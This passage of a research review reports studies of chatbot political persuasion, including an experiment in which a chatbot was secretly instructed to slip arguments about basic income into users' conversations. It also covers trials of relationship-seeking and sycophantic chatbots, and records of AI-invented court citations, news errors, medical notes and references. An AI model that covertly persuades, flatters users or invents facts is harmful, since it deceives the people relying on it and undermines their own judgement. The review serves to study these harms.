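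The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. In a further experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the gap disappeared. The AI's advantage in these conversations seems to come from how much and how fast it can write.

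Chen and colleagues found a limit to this explanation when they gave chatbots the same instruction to provide information as the *Science* experiments. The instruction did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign could not assume that asking any given model for more facts would persuade more people.

### Petitions and donations

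A person who changes an answer in a survey may not act on the new opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act, using 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. A chatbot asked each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

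The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation an average of £0.08 more from a small bonus. Signing and making a small donation take little commitment, but people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had less reason to hand over their email addresses.

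Across 15 set-ups, the correlation between how much a set-up changed opinions and how many signatures it produced was 0.05. With so few set-ups, the true correlation could still be moderate, but the comparison of instructions also suggests a weak link. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the chatbot combine all the methods.

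The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but most of the increase in signatures came from people who already had. An operator could use a chatbot to mobilise sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would not detect this effect. The team that tested the debaters also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

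### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation that the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion among people who chose their own topics. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. After participants had used the service for about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

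- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- For 1,106 people, the control group, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The remaining 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The experiment ran for eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026. The chatbot had the hidden instruction to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation and, at most once per conversation, to add one or two sentences for or against basic income where they fitted naturally.

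In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income, had a short conversation and answered the questions again. The control group's conversation was about autumn. The researchers measured the covert effect by comparing the covert group's answers before the conversation with those of the other two groups combined. They measured the overt effect by comparing the overt and control groups' answers after the conversation.

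Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month changed by 1 percentage point in the covert group and 21 points in the overt group.

The covert effect only just passed the preregistered statistical test, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect. The evidence that covert persuasion worked is therefore thin. Any effect it had was very likely small, because even the top of the confidence interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect.

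The overt result is similar to those of the earlier experiments. It equals 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range, while the conversations in the *Science* experiments typically moved opinion by 9% of the range. The 21-point rise in support is close to the 20.3 points that Chen and colleagues found for immigration. Unusually stubborn participants therefore cannot explain the small covert effect.

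### The effect on people who saw the message

One explanation is that many people never received the message. Basic income came up at least once for 60% of the covert group. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on the people who saw a mention was

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still about a sixth of the overt effect. The division assumes that the hidden instruction could change people's views only by making the chatbot mention basic income. If the instruction also slanted the chatbot's other replies about work and money, it could have changed the views of people who never saw a mention, and the division would then overstate the effect on those who did.

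Because the 60% includes mentions in which the chatbot didn't clearly argue its side, Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with a clear argument by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. This is about a fifth of the overt effect, and the top of its 95% confidence interval, 0.136, is less than two-fifths of it.

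Overall, the overt conversation had about 10.5 times the effect of the covert treatment. Missing exposure accounts for a factor of 1.7 to 2, depending on the calculation, which leaves a factor of five or six to explain.

### Why surveys and ordinary use give different results

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from attention. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in the middle of a reply about something else. In the overt conversation they came to 212 words, and the participant was there to discuss the subject. An earlier test on the same service supports this explanation, because it indicates that covert arguments can work when people are attending to the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. This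 moved views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced instruction.

Timing also matters, because the survey measured the overt effect within minutes, while a covert mention might have been weeks old. The social media effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. That comparison is less reliable, because who had a recent opening depended on people's own choices.

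Repeating the message did not seem to make it more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people predicted to give the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the first group's views moved no further than the second's.

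Exposure would probably have been even lower in ordinary use. After five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economics news story to everyone's version of the service. Exposure then nearly doubled. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections.

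The survey experiments paid people to have a conversation about politics. The field experiment paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with the chatbot on any topic, so they were not paid specifically to attend to a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had already named paid attention as perhaps the most important limit on their own results, since it was unclear whether people would sustain such demanding discussions outside a survey.

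A company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often, as Grok did in May 2025, but users might notice. Even the restrained instruction made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also a little less willing to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages during the experiment as everyone else. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that when ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, it was less persuasive to people who saw it as politically biased.

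### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues tested only one issue, basic income, which they chose because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They expect covert persuasion to be weaker on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. A company might instead slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects at once, which the experiment did not test. Outsiders would have a better chance of catching that by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

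They also tested only one instruction, which they wrote to avoid suspicion. It moved people by 0.057 standard deviations when the chatbot argued for basic income and 0.022 when it argued against. The researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, although the *Science* experiments suggest that such training could increase the effect. Participants had known the service for only about four weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. A chatbot that someone has trusted for years might have more influence. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later after finding such a small initial effect.

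A small effect can still matter in a close election. If a popular chatbot moved 1% of its users from one side to the other, it would change the margin among them by two percentage points. The experiment can't settle whether this would happen, because the confidence interval for the 1% estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The results are least reassuring about operators willing to persuade people openly. The overt conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of covert persuasion, so an operator who got one user in ten to have it would have about the same total effect as one who covertly tried to persuade every user for eight weeks, at least immediately afterwards. This assumes that the people who agreed to talk would be as easy to persuade as paid participants. Velez and colleagues think that people who raise politics with a chatbot themselves are probably harder to persuade.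 A campaign can start the conversation itself by texting voters, but these experiments do not measure how many would reply.

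## Randomised trials of AI companionship and flattery

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The analysis covered 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

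### A correlation inside a trial

The trial randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about, but participants chose how long to talk. The link between long daily use and worse outcomes is therefore only a correlation, as OpenAI also says. Loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. To test whether heavy use caused loneliness, the researchers would have had to randomly assign the amount of use as well.

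The abstract Fang and colleagues first released in March 2025 reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. OpenAI's summary also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. Both findings relied partly on how much people chose to use the chatbot. The revised abstract omits both findings and reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

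The 981 people were also a minority of the 2,539 who enrolled, as Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. The researchers excluded people who missed daily tasks, skipped surveys or used the chatbot too little, so the analysis was not by intention to treat, and the exclusions may have made the groups differ.

In a new analysis of the same trial, Shi and colleagues did find that the assigned topic affected whom people wanted to talk to. In the group assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Neither share changed much in the non-personal group. But the groups already differed at the start, when only 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI, and a gap that wide would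 be unusual by chance in groups of about 330 people. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, which helps correct for this gap. They did not observe whom people turned to afterwards.

### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Fang's trial varied the form and topic of conversation, but not how warmly the model behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a model's relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour such as claiming emotions and life experiences, joking, disclosing things about itself and showing personal interest in the user.

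They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour while it runs. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers took about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. A training algorithm then searched for a vector *v* that made the relationship-seeking reply more probable when added to the activations at one layer, and less probable when subtracted. It did not change the model's weights. In the trials, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B with

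new activations = old activations + λ*v*

and set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at 1 it sought a relationship most strongly.

A written instruction would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. However, that test used stronger steering than the trials did.

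The trials involved 3,534 UK adults, recruited to match the population in age, gender and race. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered another survey about a month later. In both trials, the researchers also randomised whether people discussed their personal wellbeing or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

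### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues use addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting more of it. A gambler may enjoy slot machines less each month but want to play them more. The researchers measured liking by asking participants how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking how sad participants felt when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress.

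The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
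| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The chatbot was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seemed conscious | +11.0 |

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Separation distress rose by about two points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so the end of the study may partly explain it. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

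At the end, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye for no extra pay, which 44% accepted. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, but they were not significantly higher for a relationship-seeking version than for a relationship-avoiding one. The behavioural evidence of attachment is therefore weaker than the survey evidence.

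The researchers also looked for people whose liking for the chatbot fell while their wanting rose, a pattern they describe as a signal of "dependency formation". They found it in 23% of participants. Liking fell in 41% of people and wanting rose in 68%, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated (0.41 × 0.68). The observed share was lower, which means wanting and liking tended to move together. The label is also too strong for a pattern that counts changes of any size over four weeks. The randomised comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern.

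Relationship-seeking made people feel slightly better just after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on their emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on their social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a small average effect of 0.2.

The researchers compared the two trials to estimate the effect of a month of AI conversation against a month without it, but they had not randomly assigned people between the trials, so the results do not establish that effect. In that comparison, a month of personal conversations brought no more benefit than a single conversation, whereas people who debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health. Within the four-week trial, which assigned topics at random, emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations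 lower among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may take the place of something more useful without doing direct harm.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the model's emotional displays seem to have put people off. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model behaved like the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, so if the trend continued, newer models would have moved closer to the level that produced the most attachment. The scores cover no later models, and one model's rating of another's relationship-seeking is a rough measure.

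### Relief from loneliness

Other experiments found that AI companions help lonely people, at least briefly. In a review, De Freitas describes his own team's paper in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which found that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Much of the benefit was among people who felt heard by the chatbot. When people used the companion every day for a week, each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up from day to day.

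Li, Folk, Dunn and colleagues (2026) found that texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot. De Freitas objects that the peers had briefly met face to face, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The objection about memory has some force, though memory made little difference in Kirk's trial. The meeting is harder to discount as an unfair advantage, because the chance of seeing someone in person is part of what a human peer offers.

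Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, but this is another correlation, since participants weren't randomly assigned to see it that way.

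Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and two weeks after the break ended the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, but their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

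About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An assistant could therefore make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they know.

The evidence for this is still thin. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, so their estimate is imprecise. People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. This may be why only 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Adjusting for the uneven losses gave similar results, but adjustment can't fully make up for missing answers. Participants also knew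 which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable.

In this trial, the benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day. If long daily use caused loneliness, heavy users should have benefited most, so the result suggests that at least part of Fang's correlation between heavy use and loneliness reflects who becomes a heavy user. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had come to rely on it for more things.

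### What flattery does to a quarrel

Kirk's steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so flattery may have caused some of the apparent effects of warmth in the trials. Other researchers have tested flattery directly.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A random half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did at the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other half did, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel and a single AI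 reply. The effects were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points.

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile. The researchers also gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

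The size of these effects depends partly on the comparison. In the imaginary quarrels, the comparison group read a reply that agreed with the human verdict against the person. This may have made people doubt themselves, so the difference between the groups probably combines the effects of flattery and criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that set out several points of view without taking sides. Each of the 1,099 participants had a single conversation, and sycophancy did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's team measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to attribute all of Cheng's effect to flattery.

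Ibrahim's team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), but they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers think that conversation with friends may feel less satisfying next to a chatbot that always seems to understand. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

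A company that reduces flattery may lose users. In another experiment by the same team, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the trials compared AI companions with different things. Companions look helpful compared with doing nothing for an hour, roughly neutral compared with word games, and worse than a person whom the user might meet again. Fang's trial compared ways of using ChatGPT, and Kirk's main comparisons were between versions of one chatbot. Neither comparison would have revealed an effect on loneliness or contentment that was the same for every version or way of use.

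Timing explains some of the remaining disagreement between the trials. De Freitas's team measured loneliness before and after each session and found that it fell. Trials lasting three or four weeks measured longer-lasting feelings and found little change. Someone may feel better after every conversation and be no less lonely at the end of the month. Kirk's engagement scores show that a developer who relies on ratings collected after a single conversation will overestimate how much people go on enjoying a warm chatbot.

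The trials may also have recruited too few people who want an AI companion. Only 4% of Kirk's participants had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support, and Zhao's had to be willing to give AI up for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. Whether people choose to talk to an AI seems to matter a good deal. In two experiments with 944 people, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random. Only those who had chosen the AI consistently rated it above a human, though its replies were no more empathetic to them than to the others. A trial that gives a companion to people who did not want one may therefore miss much of its appeal, and perhaps much of its harm. Panel studies such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follow people who did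 choose a companion, but without random assignment. Also, Fang's trial used ChatGPT and Kirk's used a research model, not commercial companion apps, some of which send pleading messages to users who try to leave.

None of these trials can measure rare, severe harm. In Kirk's trial, every conversation had a button for reporting harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. But even if none of the 1,996 people who used the chatbot came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one person in 670 over the four weeks. Among ten million users, that would be about 15,000 people. The participants also talked for only minutes a day, under supervision, and the researchers gave them educational material every week. The average effect could also be zero if a few people became much worse while many others improved slightly.

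## Recorded confabulation in courts, newsrooms, medicine and research

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

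*Mata v. Avianca* was the first well-known court case involving material invented by AI. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions about such material, and these are the best public record of confabulation outside the laboratory.

### Who files invented cases

Most counts of these decisions come from Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

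Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the file in October, when it held 2,184 cases. The United States had 1,492, partly because its court records are easier to search, and the rest came from dozens of countries. In Britain, a barrister's separate list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Courts usually did not establish which tool produced the errors. When they named one, it was ChatGPT about half the time, but in 30 to 40 cases it was a product sold specifically to lawyers. These products look up real legal documents before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which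 they still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Not every case in the database led to a punishment. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. In Canada, one lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). Lawyers who admit fault tend to fare better. A US appeals court that fined one lawyer $2,500 wrote that she would probably have received a lesser penalty if she had accepted responsibility.

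### Whether the problem is shrinking

The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models. Meanwhile, more lawyers are using AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the fall is real, errors per AI-assisted filing have probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

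Some of the fall may only reflect the delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but Charlotin had only 117 cases dated 1 October or later. At least 33 of the new entries were therefore probably older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters may still rise.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". In 2025 he suspected there were many more than he had recorded. Both may be true, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

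### A murder appeal in New Mexico

In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe lawyer, took on the appeal of a man sentenced to life in prison for murder. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". ChatGPT invented police testimony and witnesses, which ended up in his main brief. One invented detail was that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

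The New Mexico Supreme Court noticed and ordered Aarons to explain himself at a hearing on 21 August 2026. On 9 September it held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. The mistake also set the client back, because the public defender who took over his appeal had to start again. The appeal was still undecided when The Jerusalem Post ran Reuters' report on the ruling, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

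Aarons had given ChatGPT the trial record, so his case is closer to a failed summary test than to a failed closed-book test. Checking his brief meant comparing it with that record. An invented citation is much easier to catch, because anyone can search for the decision it names. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common error in Charlotin's cases up to December 2025. That may be partly because they are the easiest to prove. Misrepresented precedents, which are real decisions that do not support the argument, were also frequent, and finding them requires reading the decision.

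Courts also detect more errors than most institutions because each side has a reason to check the other's work. A New York judge ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Judges explain their decisions in writing, often in public, so someone like Charlotin can count them. Errors are more likely to go unnoticed when nobody opposes a filing, or when the parties settle before a judge reads it.

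### News answers and search summaries

Nobody checks most chatbot answers about the news, so broadcasters tested a sample. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others, 22 organisations from 18 countries in all. Their journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They checked whether each answer got the facts right, credited the right sources and separated fact from opinion.

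The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, the EBU and BBC report. They found problems in 81% when minor ones were included, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

The 45% figure includes problems other than confabulation. The most common significant problem was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, and an answer can be true even if it credits the wrong source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 17%, assuming each assistant gave the same number of answers. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on AI companies and were judging how assistants treated journalism like their own. Still, they read the answers more closely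 than ordinary users usually have time to.

The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. A test by NPR and the company NewsGuard in August 2026 partly overlapped with that research, but its questions were based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Because every question contained a falsehood, the test is a better guide to how these products handle propaganda than to how often they get ordinary news wrong.

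Errors in search summaries can reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews had included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice. Google later removed some of its health summaries. The newspaper collected examples instead of testing a random sample.

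Some websites also publish invented material as news. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted at least five made-up experts from the group in two months of 2026. The group could spot them because it knows its own staff, but a reader would have had to look up each name.

### Notes of medical appointments

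Some doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to an appointment and write the notes. Before approving 20 companies to sell them, the Canadian province of Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports the results for the approved systems:

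| Error in the notes | Systems, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed mental health details in both tests | 6 |

Some systems added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Others recorded that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient had anxiety, though neither had come up. If a later doctor relied on the false record of "no masses found", a patient might miss an examination they needed.

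The results count systems that made an error at least once, not the share of notes with errors. If every system were equally likely to invent something in each of its two notes, and the notes were independent, a rate of about 26% per note would lead 9 of 20 systems to do so at least once. With only two recordings, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The companies also produced the notes on their own premises and declared them unedited, but nobody watched, so a company could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

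Ontario approved these systems because accuracy made up only 4% of the available points, compared with 30% for having a presence in the province. A company could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

The province's minister replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also considers the errors manageable if buyers choose carefully and people review the notes. A doctor reviewing the notes would probably recognise an invented blood test as wrong, but a missing detail is harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to it. At the time of the audit, the systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had read the notes. The audit did not look at real patients'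 records, so it cannot show how many errors doctors corrected or whether any patient came to harm.

### Invented references in research

Unlike the court database, scientific papers provide a total against which to count errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large publication databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they had not found.

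Some real references also fail such a check, for instance because they contain a typing error or come from an obscure journal that the databases do not cover. The researchers therefore used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline. In a made-up example, if they could not find 15 of every 1,000 references in 2021 and 19 of every 1,000 in 2025, they would estimate that AI had invented the extra four, without having to identify which ones.

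The table shows their estimates for August 2025 in three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and one archive of journal articles.

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
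| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, so the problem extends beyond a handful of fraudulent papers. The rate was higher in papers whose wording suggested AI use, and among small teams and authors with few earlier publications. One likely explanation is that researchers ask a chatbot for references and do not check them all. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models invented references when asked to cite sources, but gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for them.

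Existing checks removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references they could not find, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there when the papers appeared in journals. They call science arguably the best case for catching invented material, because publications are so well indexed. But court decisions are also easy to look up, and a legal brief usually has an opponent with a reason to check it, which a scientific paper often lacks.

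The true number is probably higher than their estimate. They looked only for titles that do not exist, so they missed real papers cited for claims those papers do not make, which they believe is a more common error. They also accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference would have been counted as real if enough authors had copied it from one another. The data end in August 2025, so they do not show whether newer models have reversed the rise, as Charlotin's figures suggest may be happening in courts.

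Official and commercial reports have no comparable audit. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic found that the report cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a publication by KPMG, another large consulting firm, was full of AI hallucinations. These cases came to light because an outsider checked the references, and no one knows how many similar reports remain unchecked.

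### False statements about real people

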